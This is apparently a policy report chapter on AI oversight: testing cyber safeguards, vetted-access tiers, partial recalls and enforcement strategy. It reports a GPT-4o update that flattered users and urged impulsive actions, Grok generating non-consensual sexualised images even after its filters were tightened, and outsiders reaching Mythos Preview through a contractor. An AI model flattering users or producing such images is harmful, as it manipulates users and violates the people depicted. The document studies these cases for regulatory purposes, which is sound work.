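Defenders look for a flaw, write an exploit to show that it is serious, and repair the flaw. They may then rerun the exploit to check the repair. Attackers need the same flaw and the same exploit, so a defender's request may be identical to an attacker's. Penetration testers go further and break into a company's systems, which is lawful because they have a contract with the company. A classifier reading the conversation may never see that contract and could not easily verify it.

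Anthropic has dealt with this by moving the line between allowed and blocked tasks. Since version 5.1, Fable can look for flaws, but requests to write exploits, carry out penetration tests or search compiled programs for flaws still go to an Opus model. The rule for compiled programs is probably there because a program's makers usually have its source code, while an attacker often doesn't. The line is imperfect, because finding a flaw also helps an attacker, and a defender who can't write an exploit may struggle to persuade a busy company to fix the flaw.

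Blocking more would greatly hinder defenders, because flaws that a weaker model misses stay open until someone else finds them. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic tested its models on 1,829 flaws that were already known. Opus 5.5, running without its safeguards, found 81.3% of them, while Mythos 5.2 found 89.6%. An engineer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled the previous version's results in finding flaws.

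Biology has the same problem. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it. Anthropic also cites captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating the toxic parts of a snake venom. A classifier can learn to tell a patient's question about a blood test from a virologist's question about a virus, but it has much more trouble telling an honest virologist from a dishonest one, especially if the dishonest one has a plausible story. To tell them apart, a developer has to know who is asking, which is why Anthropic offers looser safeguards to defenders and scientists it has vetted.

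### What a testable order would contain

An order to "prevent assistance with cyberattacks" would be too vague for a regulator to show that a developer had disobeyed it. A testable order for a hosted model might instead read roughly like this, with invented numbers:

> The model must not produce working exploits for software in public use, but it may still find and repair flaws. The safeguards must stop at least 99% of the regulator's test requests. They may wrongly block no more than 0.1% of all requests and no more than 5% of routine security work. CAISI will test the model within 14 days, again after 90 days, and whenever the developer changes the model or its safeguards.

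The *task class* has to specify what is forbidden and what stays allowed. The test should measure whether users can get a working exploit from the whole system, including any weaker model that answers blocked requests. Counting refusals would miss a rerouted request that still led to an exploit. Testers already have tools for this, such as ExploitBench, which UK AISI and CAISI used in their joint assessment of Kimi K3. It tracks how far a model gets towards exploiting 41 real flaws in the Chrome browser's V8 engine.

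Verifying a *block rate* takes many tests. To be 95% confident that a filter blocks at least 99% of a kind of request, a tester needs about 300 varied examples with no failures. For 99.9%, the tester needs about 3,000. The order should also state whether the tester may try to get past the safeguards, because plain requests are much easier to block. At least some of the test requests should stay secret, because a developer that knows them in advance can train the filter on them.

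Without a *false-alarm ceiling*, a developer could comply by blocking the whole subject, as Anthropic did with biology at launch. The separate limit for routine security work protects the people most affected by false alarms, since their requests would hardly affect an average over all traffic. Measuring false alarms requires someone to read a sample of blocked requests and judge which were harmless, so the order should set privacy rules for this review. The regulator could accept a higher ceiling in the first few weeks and lower it later, given how much Anthropic improved its filters between June and November.

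The *tester* should be independent of the developer and publish its results. CAISI tested Fable 5's safeguards in June, but the public knows its verdict only from Anthropic. The tester should examine the model with the safeguards on and off to see how much they contribute. Moonshot published a similar comparison of scores with and without the data cuts, and Maier suggests asking other developers to do the same.

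A *retest date* matters because the product keeps changing. Anthropic changed Fable's safeguards at least four times between the end of June and November, so a test from July would reveal little about the model people use now. If other available models can do the blocked task equally well by the time of the retest, the block prevents less harm, and the regulator has a reason to relax it.

For an open-weight model, the test has to come before the weights are published, and it should include attempts to retrain the model, since someone who buys computing time could do the same. Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November, which would have left an outside tester 12 days.

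## Can access be limited to vetted users?

A developer can limit a hosted model to vetted users, and Anthropic and OpenAI already do this with the models that are best at hacking. Vetting can separate defenders from attackers whose requests look the same to a classifier. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had run into high refusal rates across the leading models. The developers responded with usage tiers, each with its own conditions on who may use the model, for what and how much. People in a higher tier get looser safeguards or a stronger model in return for less privacy and more rules.

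### How a usage tier is built

Suppose a 30-person security firm breaks into companies' systems with their permission, and Claude keeps refusing to write the exploits the firm needs. The firm would apply for Red Team Access, the middle of three tiers in the *Cyber Verification Program*, which Anthropic expanded in October.

The identity check comes first. The firm gives its legal name, address and registration number, and the person applying shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie.

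Anthropic then checks the purpose, mostly by looking at what kind of business the applicant runs. A testing accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw is enough. A smaller firm without either needs a registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a recent report or client reference. The firm must also attest that it runs background checks, controls its staff's devices and uses logins that resist phishing, so the check depends partly on the firm's honesty.

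The contract approves the firm to use the model only on its own systems, so it needs separate approval for its client work. Clients may then receive finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed, but they may not prompt the model. OpenAI's contract for its similar programme forbids sharing credentials and requires customers to report suspected misuse. Customers who break the terms must also cover other people's losses, without the usual limits on liability.

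Anthropic caps Red Team Access at 75 people per organisation. An organisation that exceeds the cap loses the access in all its workspaces on Anthropic's developer platform until it is back within the limit. Anthropic also keeps the organisation's conversations by default so that staff can review the ones its systems flag, and it can narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees a breach of its policies. Withdrawing access works quickly on a hosted model, but it doesn't recover exploits the organisation has already written.

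A verified account is worth stealing, so checking the person's identity once is not enough. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* distinguishes proving who someone is from protecting their later logins. Since October, OpenAI has required individual members to register a physical security key. This stops a thief who has only a password, but it doesn't stop a member from misusing the model.

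### Limits on who, for what and how much

Restricting access to vetted users suits dangers where a single good answer could enable the harm and few honest people need that answer, such as work on dangerous pathogens. It relies on being able to recognise honest users, for example through a licence or an employer. It does nothing to stop a model from misbehaving by itself. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) acknowledges that reduced safeguards add risks from misalignment as well as misuse.

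Limits on what access can be used for suit subjects that interest both honest and dishonest users. Daybreak, OpenAI's security programme, has a Blue tier for ordinary defence and a Red tier for advanced research. OpenAI tested how often its models completed requests for advanced work such as chains of exploits. The ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them, the same model in the Blue tier completed 2.0%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only in the Red tier, completed 95.0%. Someone who steals a Blue account therefore gets help with analysing malware but almost none with the most dangerous work.

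Limits on *how much* suit harms that need many answers, such as scams or distillation. If someone wants N answers, can get c from each account and pays k to open one, the total cost is

k × N / c.

Someone who wants a million answers under a cap of 1,000 per account needs 1,000 accounts. At $5 per false account, they cost $5,000. If an identity check raises the price to $200, they cost $200,000. The cap and the identity check therefore work best together. A cap alone has to be very low, because the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic traced to resold accounts in China averaged fewer than 700 per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach.

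Anthropic's security tiers limit how many people have access but not how many requests they can make. This reduces the number of staff who could leak access, but one insider could still run the model at scale, and Anthropic would have to notice this in the logs.

### What checking nationality would take

Neither company's identity checks would have solved Anthropic's problem in June, when the order applied to foreign nationals. An internet address shows only a user's approximate location, which users can falsify by rerouting their traffic. Most American driving licences don't show citizenship either, so every user would have to supply a passport, a birth certificate or proof of permanent residence. Export law also treats refugees and people granted asylum like permanent residents, so the developer would have to recognise their papers. Immigration status can also change.

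The developer would then have to link the result to the person using the model. This is feasible for a personal account with a security key. But a company that builds a product on the model sends all its customers' requests through a few shared API keys, so it would have to check each customer's nationality itself and pass the result on with each request. Software agents that run overnight for a whole team would need a separate rule. Even if only 0.5% of checks wrongly failed, a service with ten million users would lock out 50,000 people who were entitled to use it.

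OpenAI and Anthropic avoid most of this by restricting how vetted customers may serve others. Such restrictions are practical for a few thousand organisations, but they would end most products built on a general model.

### What the programmes have done so far

Anthropic began *Project Glasswing* (2026) in April by giving Claude Mythos Preview to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more organisations in June. The company looked for organisations whose code would cause a catastrophe if attackers broke into it, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect over 100 million people. In October it moved Glasswing members into Specialized Access, the highest of three access tiers, and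 opened the two lower tiers to applications.

OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, is now part of Daybreak. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) listed 17 participants in April, and OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) reported 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces by September.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest security tier | Defense Access, for organisations and individuals | Daybreak Blue, for organisations and individuals |
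| Higher tiers | Red Team Access (up to 75 people) and Specialized Access (up to 25), organisations only | Daybreak Red, organisations only, with a further approval for GPT-6 Cyber |
| Numbers admitted | About 200 organisations in Glasswing by June | 2,000 organisations and workspaces by September |
| Target for a decision | Two days for Defense Access, two weeks for Red Team Access (currently longer), none for Specialized Access | None published |
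| After a refusal | May reapply after seven days | May retry if the system offers it; support staff cannot override the decision |

Both programmes turn away people they should admit. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, an earlier description of its scheme, said the company expected to "occasionally decline eligible applications incorrectly" and offered an appeal form. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher at a large company wrote that Anthropic had accepted them at once, while OpenAI had rejected them even though they had passed its identity check. An OpenAI representative replied that the programme allowed no retries or appeals.

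OpenAI also removed some approved individuals by mistake while correcting a fault in its verification process. It apologised and asked them to reapply, but didn't promise to restore their access. One of them wrote in *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account* that they had been a member for more than a month but were found ineligible when they reapplied. These individual complaints don't show how common such errors are, but neither user had anyone to turn to who could change the result.

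The most serious known failure involved Mythos Preview. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that a group of outsiders had been using the model since its release. Anthropic had screened its customers carefully, but the group got in through a contractor where one member worked, and guessed the model's location from leaked information about Anthropic's past practices. The group reportedly didn't use the model for attacks.

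### Who should draw up the list?

Anthropic chose the first Glasswing members itself. A company can choose quickly and knows its customers, but it earns money from the organisations it admits and may have reasons to refuse a competitor.

According to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*, White House officials objected to a plan that would have given about 120 organisations in total access to Mythos, citing security and a shortage of computing power. An Anthropic spokesperson replied in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) that "compute is not a constraint". About a month later, after further talks with the government, the company admitted a larger group of 150. Anthropic now reviews all applications for Specialized Access together with the US government.

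OpenAI accepted a looser version of this for the GPT-5.6 preview. Its executives said in WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them* that the company sent the government a list of customers and received feedback, but they couldn't share how officials decided. A rejected customer can't find out who refused them, because the company can blame the government and the government can say it only gave advice.

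A licensing authority would at least have to take responsibility for each decision. In ordinary export control, a company applies to BIS, and other departments can object. A 1995 executive order gives the government 90 days to settle the application or refer it to the president, and the applicant can appeal. BIS can also approve a foreign company in advance as a "validated end-user", which then receives certain goods without individual licences. This is close to a vetted tier, but BIS can withdraw the status. In August 2025 it announced that it would do so for the Chinese factories of Samsung and SK Hynix, two South Korean chipmakers.

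A licensing authority would be too slow for most users. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced security tools. The US Bureau of Industry and Security handles around 40,000 licence applications a year. At that rate, 200,000 applications would take five years. A licensing authority could manage the highest tier, which has only hundreds of members. For the lower tiers, a government could publish the criteria, let companies apply them, and let rejected applicants appeal to an independent reviewer. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually run this kind of security work.

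### What happened with clozapine

Doctors and drug regulators have much longer experience with vetted access. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves some drugs on the condition that only certified doctors prescribe them, only certified pharmacies dispense them, and patients undergo monitoring. Clozapine was one such drug. It helps many people with schizophrenia when other drugs have failed, but in a little under 1% of patients it causes a dangerous loss of the white blood cells that fight infection.

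The FDA approved clozapine in 1989 on the principle of "no blood, no drug". In the monitoring programme's last years, patients had a blood test every week for six months, every two weeks for the next six months, and then every month for as long as they took the drug. Doctors reported the results to a central registry, and pharmacies needed the registry's authorisation to dispense it.

In the first five years, 382 of 99,502 registered patients developed the blood disorder and 12 died of it. Gilbert Honigfeld and colleagues estimated in 1998 that 149 would have died without the system, based on rates from before the monitoring began. Better treatment of infections may explain part of the difference. The estimate also includes any deaths prevented by the blood tests, which doctors can order without a registry.

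Restricting clozapine through a registry harmed patients who never got the drug. About a third of people with schizophrenia benefit little from other antipsychotics, but only around 4% of American patients were taking clozapine. Clozapine also reduces suicide attempts, so going without it can be fatal. The registry was only part of the reason for the low use, since some doctors also feared the drug's other side effects. New Zealand required blood tests too, yet it had one of the highest rates of use in a 2017 comparison of 17 countries.

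In November 2021 the manufacturers moved the registry to a new system, and many doctors and pharmacists couldn't get into it. Patients who stop clozapine suddenly can relapse quickly. Within days the FDA told pharmacists they could dispense the drug without authorisation, and it never fully restored the old rule. In November 2024 its advisers voted 14 to 1 that the programme was no longer necessary for safety. The FDA stopped enforcing it in February 2025 and formally ended it that June. It said the risk remained but doctors could manage it without a registry, and that ending the programme would make the drug easier to get. It still recommends the blood tests.

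The FDA's decision is a weak argument against vetting hackers. Clozapine mainly endangers the patient, whose doctor has good reason to be careful, while a dangerous AI model endangers strangers, and some applicants will lie. Fentanyl medicines that act within minutes are a closer comparison, because people seek them for misuse. The FDA required doctors to pass a test and limited these medicines to patients already used to strong opioids, because the drugs can stop the breathing of people who aren't. Jeffrey Rollman and colleagues found in 2019 that between 35% and 55% of the patients who received them were not used to opioids, even though everyone had completed the paperwork.

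The main lesson of the clozapine case for AI is that the registry itself can fail. A faulty update cut off patients in 2021, much as OpenAI's verification fault cut off approved defenders. Members who have already passed a check should keep their access for a fixed period during repairs, unless there is a specific reason to suspect them. The regulator should also count the people who needed access and didn't get it, because they won't appear on a developer's list of members.

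### Should defenders get access first?

The case for giving defenders access first is that if only they have the best model for a few months, they can find and fix security flaws before criminals get a similar model. Anthropic estimated in June that many other companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months.

Defenders have found many serious flaws. Glasswing's first 50 or so partners reported over 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic also scanned open-source software. Reviewers, nearly all from outside security firms, assessed 1,752 flaws that the model had rated high or critical. They confirmed that 90.6% were real and that 62.4% were as severe as the model had estimated.

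Finding a flaw doesn't make anyone safer until someone repairs it. Anthropic says the bottleneck is now checking, disclosing and patching flaws. A repair can even help attackers for a while, because they can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw, then attack everyone who hasn't updated. The head start from limiting access to vetted users is therefore much more valuable to a company that installs updates within days than to a hospital that takes a year.

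Critics can object that limiting access to vetted users favours the biggest companies. Eight of the 17 participants OpenAI named in April were banks or investment firms, and most of the rest were established technology companies. Supporters can reply that flaws in these companies' systems affect the most people. OpenAI has also promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support, starting with American water utilities, local governments, small banks and similar defenders. Anthropic has set aside $35 million in credits for work on open-source software. But funding can't help a testing firm founded this summer meet Anthropic's one-year rule for small firms, and that firm has to compete with rivals whose staff have the better tool.

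Foreign defenders face a similar barrier. The countries named in Capital Brief's *Anthropic expands Mythos to 200 organisations, Australia among new partners* are mostly rich US allies, plus India, and none is in Africa or Latin America. OpenAI's programme is not available in every region. A partial solution is to share the model's output but not the model itself. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes products in which Mythos works in the background and the customer receives only a patch or an alert. Customers who can't prompt the model can't easily ask it for an exploit, so they need much less vetting.

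The risk of political selection is harder to judge. No public evidence shows that officials have removed an organisation for political reasons, but outsiders would have trouble noticing if they had. Anthropic declined to name the organisations it added in June, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). According to SecurityBrief, OpenAI argues that access should depend on verification and accountability, and that nobody should decide centrally who gets to defend themselves. Published criteria and accreditation by outside bodies leave less room for favouritism, but they apply mainly to the lower tiers, and the government helps choose who gets access to the highest tier.

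Loss of privacy is the drawback members can least avoid. They submit an ID and sometimes a selfie, which Persona, an outside verification company, stores for Anthropic. Anthropic's staff can view them when someone appeals. The stored conversations are more sensitive, because a security team's prompts may describe unfixed holes in its own network, which anyone who stole the logs could target. Anthropic's system that lets customers store these logs themselves isn't generally available yet. Until it is, a cautious bank has to weigh the chance that the model finds flaws against the risk of storing descriptions of them with another company.

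## What can a partial recall of a model achieve?

Unlike vetting, which changes who can use a model, a partial recall takes away part of what users already have: one version, one feature, one sales channel or one national market. Companies and governments have tried partial recalls of chatbots, an image editor and self-driving cars.

### Recall and withdrawal in EU law

The EU's AI Act distinguishes between withdrawing and recalling an AI system. According to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a withdrawal aims to keep a system that is still in the supply chain off the market. A recall aims to get a system back from the organisations that use it, take it out of service or disable it.

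Both definitions cover AI *systems*, such as a chatbot or a program that screens job applicants. A general-purpose model is a component that many systems share. Article 93 lets the Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but the Act doesn't define withdrawal or recall for models.

The Commission would presumably apply the definitions by analogy, with some odd results. A hosted model generates each answer on request, so withdrawing it also disables it for existing users, which makes withdrawal and recall the same thing. Withdrawing an open-weight model stops new downloads, while recalling it targets copies that people already hold. But a recall only has to aim at disabling those copies, so a provider that asks every known user to delete the files may have recalled the model in the legal sense even if most users keep them. The Commission could avoid disputes over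 whether a provider has complied by stating in each request what must happen to which copies.

A recall can be partial in four ways:

- **Version.** The developer returns users to an earlier version. This suits a fault that an update introduced.
- **Feature.** The developer switches off one function, such as image editing, for everyone. This suits a danger that comes from a separable function.
- **Sales channel.** The developer stops offering the model through one app, cloud or partner. This suits a danger that depends on how that channel spreads the answers.
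- **National market.** The developer or a government ends access in one country. This suits a breach of that country's law.

### Returning to an earlier version

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on Friday 25 April 2025. By Sunday it was clear that the new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. That night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began moving everyone back to the previous version. This took about 24 hours because staff wanted to avoid causing new faults, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

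No government ordered this rollback, and the conditions were nearly ideal. OpenAI ran ChatGPT on servers it controlled, and the new version was only days old, so hardly anyone had built anything on it. The fault had also arrived with the update. OpenAI suspected that several changes had combined to cause it, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but it didn't have to confirm this before going back to the earlier version. Writing a filter, by contrast, requires a developer to understand what went wrong first.

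OpenAI's tests before the launch had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and launched anyway. A regulator that orders a return to an earlier version therefore needs a test for the fault, to confirm that the earlier version doesn't share it. It also has to name the version precisely. OpenAI had already released five major updates under the name GPT-4o, so an order against "GPT-4o" could have meant any of them.

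### Switching off a feature

On 29 December 2025, Elon Musk's social network X began letting users edit photos on the platform with Grok, the chatbot made by his company xAI. Many used it to undress women and children in pictures without their consent. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images it thought Grok had posted to X in the next 11 days. From this sample, it estimated that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images, of which some 23,000 appeared to show children, according to PPC Land's *Dutch court bans Grok from generating non-consensual nude images* (2026). The estimate for children rests on 101 images in the sample, so sampling error alone could make it a fifth too high or too low.

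The companies restricted the feature in steps:

- On 4 January, xAI added filters against requests for sexualised content involving minors.
- On 9 January, X limited image generation by the Grok account to paying subscribers.
- On 14 January, X announced that nobody, including subscribers, could use the Grok account to put real people in revealing clothing. It also promised to block such edits wherever they were illegal.
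- On 20 January, xAI tightened its filters against nudity and against edits of existing photos.

Charging for a feature makes fewer people use it and links each request to a payment, but the feature works as before. X also didn't apply the charge everywhere. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported that the standalone Grok app still made pictures for free. Engadget's *UK regulator Ofcom opens a formal investigation into X over CSAM scandal* reported that three days later, people who hadn't paid could still generate images through the Grok tab on X's website and app.

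The wider restriction of 14 January also had gaps. Nine Reuters reporters sent Grok clothed photos of themselves and each other and asked for sexualised versions, often adding that the person had not agreed. Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and 29 of 43 in late January, after xAI had tightened its filters again. With so few requests, the drop from 82% to 67% could be chance. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused the same or nearly identical requests, so a better filter was technically possible.

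The restrictions reduced the harm done by publishing the images on X. The Reuters reporters found that Grok's public account there had stopped producing the earlier flood of images. Much of the harm had come from publication, since strangers could see the pictures and copy the idea. People could still make the pictures privately and post them elsewhere.

#### Regulators and a court

Ofcom (2026), the British media regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. It could not investigate the standalone Grok service for creating illegal images, because the Online Safety Act generally covers what users share with each other, not what a chatbot makes for one person. The law therefore had the same gap as X's first restriction. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) was still open in October, but Ofcom had narrowed it to X's duties on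 illegal content.

The European Commission opened its own case against X on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. An official told reporters that X's measures had not convinced the Commission, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Commission launches inquiry under DSA into X*. But the Commission saw no need for immediate action, heise online's *Sexual deepfakes from Grok on X* reported. An EU ban on AI tools for undressing people took effect in early December. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) asks whether Europe needed another rule or only had to enforce existing ones.

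A Dutch court moved faster. Offlimits, a nonprofit that fights online sexual abuse, sued in February. On 6 March, the companies' lawyers categorically denied that Grok could still produce such images, but three days later Offlimits used it to make a sexualised video from a photo of a real person. On 26 March, the Amsterdam court ruled that the companies had failed to show that their safeguards worked.

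Golunova (2026) describes the court's order in *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes*. Grok may not digitally undress residents of the Netherlands without their explicit permission, and X may not offer Grok on its platform while Grok does so. The companies must explain to Offlimits in writing how they have complied. Each faces a penalty of €100,000 a day for noncompliance, up to €10 million, a limit it would reach after 100 days.

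The court banned one feature and made a sales channel depend on compliance with the ban. X loses the whole product if xAI's filter fails, so it has a reason to check the filter. The territorial limit is harder to apply. Offlimits (2026) argues that the order works worldwide, because Grok doesn't check where the person in a photo lives and so can't offer the function safely to anyone. Offlimits won the case, so this is one side's reading, but the same reasoning applied in June, when Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign.

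### Blocking one country

Indonesia and Malaysia were the first countries to block Grok, Indonesia on 10 January and Malaysia within a day. The Philippines announced a ban on 15 January. According to the Lowy Institute, all three governments presented their bans as temporary, to end when the companies obeyed local law and improved their safeguards. ContentAsia's *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block* (2026) reports that Malaysia and the Philippines had restored access by 26 January. The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia lets Grok resume, lifting ban over sexualised images* (2026) dates Indonesia's decision to 1 February. Indonesia said it would keep checking the new safeguards and could bring the ban back, according to Marketing-Interactive.

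Three governments obtained promises within about three weeks, while Ofcom's investigation was still running nine months later. They probably deserve only part of the credit, because London, Brussels and California were pressing xAI at the same time. There is also little public evidence that the safeguards Malaysia accepted were good. Reuters got Grok to comply with most of its requests on 27 and 28 January, after Malaysia had lifted its block, but the reporters were in Britain and the United States, where the filters may have been looser.

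A national block is also poorly suited to this harm. It stops people in Indonesia from using Grok, apart from those who disguise their location, but it doesn't stop someone in another country from using Grok to undress a photo of an Indonesian woman. Blocking a model in one country makes sense when the danger falls on its users, as with bad medical advice, but much less sense when users endanger other people.

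### Recalling a car by software update

American car regulators have much more practice with this kind of order. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) treats a software fault like a bad brake, so the manufacturer must file a recall, tell the owners and provide a remedy, even if it is an update sent over the internet.

A partial recall worked well for a simple feature in early 2022, when Tesla recalled 53,822 cars because their experimental driver-assistance software let them roll through some stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour. Tesla switched the function off with a software update. The engineers had written the rolling stop as a separate function, so they could remove it without changing the rest of the software.

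NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, had been investigating crashes in which drivers relied too much on Autopilot, Tesla's system for steering and keeping speed. In December 2023 Tesla recalled just over 2 million cars, nearly all those it had sold in the United States, although it disagreed with the agency's analysis. A software update added warnings and checks that drivers were paying attention, and it could lock drivers out of the system if they repeatedly failed the checks.

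In April 2024 NHTSA closed the original investigation, in which it had reviewed 956 crashes, and opened a new one into whether the remedy worked. It cited crashes in cars that already had the update, and soon counted 20 such crashes. It also objected that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. The new investigation was still open in early 2025.

Twenty crashes among 2 million cars don't prove that the update failed, since it may have prevented others. To judge its effect, NHTSA would need the crash rate per mile on Autopilot before and after the update, with similar drivers and roads. But NHTSA was right to treat installation and effect as separate questions. Driver inattention is a broader problem than a rolling stop, and no single function causes it. Filters against sexualised images are closer to the Autopilot remedy than to the rolling-stop one, because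 they are meant to change how a product responds to people who misuse it.

### Half a fleet

A regulator can reduce the number of units of a product in use without changing the product, as California did with Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. On 10 August 2023 the state's utilities commission allowed Cruise to charge for driverless rides across San Francisco at all hours. A week later a Cruise car carrying a passenger collided with a fire engine. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) then had the company halve its fleet, to no more than 50 cars by day and 150 at night, while the department investigated.

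On 2 October a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but still hit her, then stopped. It then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. Halving the fleet should roughly halve the number of dangerous situations its cars get into, but it wouldn't make the remaining cars any safer, because they would still run the same software.

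The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. It said that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented their safety, because the company had not disclosed the dragging at their first meeting. A law firm that Cruise hired found that employees had tried to show the full video but had internet trouble, and never mentioned the dragging aloud. The suspension was partial, since Cruise kept its permit to test cars with a safety driver and its competitor Waymo went on carrying passengers.

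Two days after California's DMV suspended its driverless permits, Cruise stopped its driverless cars across the country. It later recalled the software in all 950 of its cars. Its chief executive resigned, it dismissed about a quarter of its staff, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. The suspension did not end driverless cars in San Francisco, where Waymo kept operating. Cruise might have recovered too if officials had still believed what it told them.

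### Why models are harder to recall

Recalling a version of a model may break products that other companies have built on it, whereas a car recall leaves the driver with a car. An insurer that uses a model to sort claims, for example, may have spent months writing instructions that suit one version. Another version might put the claim number in a different place, and the program that reads the answer would fail. Customers who have retrained the recalled version also lose that work, because it changed only that version's weights.

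Private users can also depend on a particular version. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and so many people objected that the company restored it for paying customers within days. O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to put the right to restrict a model into their contracts before they need it.

The earlier version may be dangerous too. It may lack filters that the developer has added since, and attackers have had longer to find its jailbreaks. If several generations share the dangerous ability, going back one version achieves little. O'Brien and colleagues therefore include the option of pulling several versions at once when nobody knows which one is safe. But the further back the developer goes, the more its customers lose.

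Copies of a model at cloud partners complicate any recall. Cloud services often let customers stay on one fixed version, so those customers may still be using the faulty version after the developer returns its own app to an earlier one. Some partners hold the weights, so the developer depends on them to act. O'Brien and colleagues want cloud and computing providers to adopt the same emergency procedures as the developer.

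A developer can withdraw an open-weight model but can't enforce a recall. Users may have retrained the model, compressed it and shared the results under other names, and no list of these copies exists.

### What an order needs

A recall order should begin with an inventory of deployments, which the developer keeps up to date before any emergency. The inventory should identify each version in use by a unique identifier and list the apps, clouds and countries where it is available, who holds its weights, and which customers run essential services on it. With such a list, officials could have asked X in January why its restriction covered the Grok account but not the Grok tab.

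The *fallback model* must pass tests showing that it lacks the fault that led to the recall and can do the work that essential customers need. Sometimes people have to do that work instead. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' scenarios, attackers use a leaked model to break through the filters of a stronger hosted one. The company considers leaving trusted customers connected, but realises that attackers could break into their accounts. It therefore removes the hosted model for everyone and helps safety-critical customers switch to weaker systems or human operators.

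The *notice period* can be shortest for the dangerous function and longer for the rest of the model. A deadline alone would not reassure a hospital, any more than it reassured Rusal's customers, if the hospital had nothing to switch to. With invented numbers, the timetable for recalling one version of a hosted model might be:

| Deadline | What the developer must do |
|---|---|
| 6 hours | Block the dangerous function on every channel, and alert cloud partners and essential services |
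| 24 hours | Move ordinary users to the fallback model, and give the regulator the current inventory |
| 14 days | Move business customers, after giving them both versions to compare, with the dangerous function still blocked |
| 30 days | Report which copies have changed, which have not and why, and let an independent tester repeat the original test |

*Proof of completion* must show that every copy changed and that the change removed the danger. For the first, American carmakers already file quarterly reports on how many recalled cars they have repaired. The second requires a tester who tries to get past the remedy, as Offlimits did in the Netherlands. According to Digital Policy Alert, Ofcom planned a similar audit of Grok on X in February and March, using its own accounts and devices.

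Some tests need legal permission. The companies admitted to the Dutch court that they had not tried prompts that specified a minor's age, because making such images would itself be illegal. The court found this hard to reconcile with their claim that Grok could not produce such images. In November 2025 the British government proposed letting authorised organisations run these tests, and an order about child abuse material or weapons would have to name a tester with similar legal protection.

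## When should a regulator escalate, and when should it ease off?

A regulator who can block a capability, limit a model to vetted users or recall one version has to decide which measure to use first and when to switch to another. In other fields, some regulators start with persuasion and get tougher only if the company doesn't respond. Others, such as American bank supervisors, tie each step to a numerical threshold.

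### Persuasion first

The legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite argued in their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation* that regulators should try persuasion first. Their *enforcement pyramid* has persuasion at the bottom, then warning letters, civil penalties, criminal penalties and, at the top, suspension or loss of the company's licence. The regulator moves up if the company doesn't cooperate and back down when it does. The pyramid narrows because the regulator should need each step less often than the one below it.

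The sanctions at the top of the pyramid matter even if the regulator hardly ever uses them. In *Responsive regulation*, a later summary of the theory, Braithwaite explains that companies are more willing to solve a problem cooperatively when they know the regulator can take tougher action. The theory only presumes that regulators should start at the bottom, so they may skip steps for a good reason.

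The political scientist John Scholz used game theory to model enforcement as a repeated game in which a company can comply or cheat, and a regulator can cooperate or punish. Under his assumptions, the regulator often does best with "tit for tat", which means cooperating until the company cheats, punishing it immediately, and forgiving it as soon as it complies again. Under this strategy, a company that always cheats gains from the regulator's trust only once.

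Braithwaite found through interviews in drug companies, coal mines and nursing homes that some managers complied with costly rules even when they faced almost no risk of punishment, because they thought the rules were right or simply because they were the law. Treating these managers as criminals from the start insults them and can turn a whole industry against the regulator. Other managers exploit a regulator who only ever persuades. Since officials can't easily tell the two groups apart in advance, they start gently and see how the company responds.

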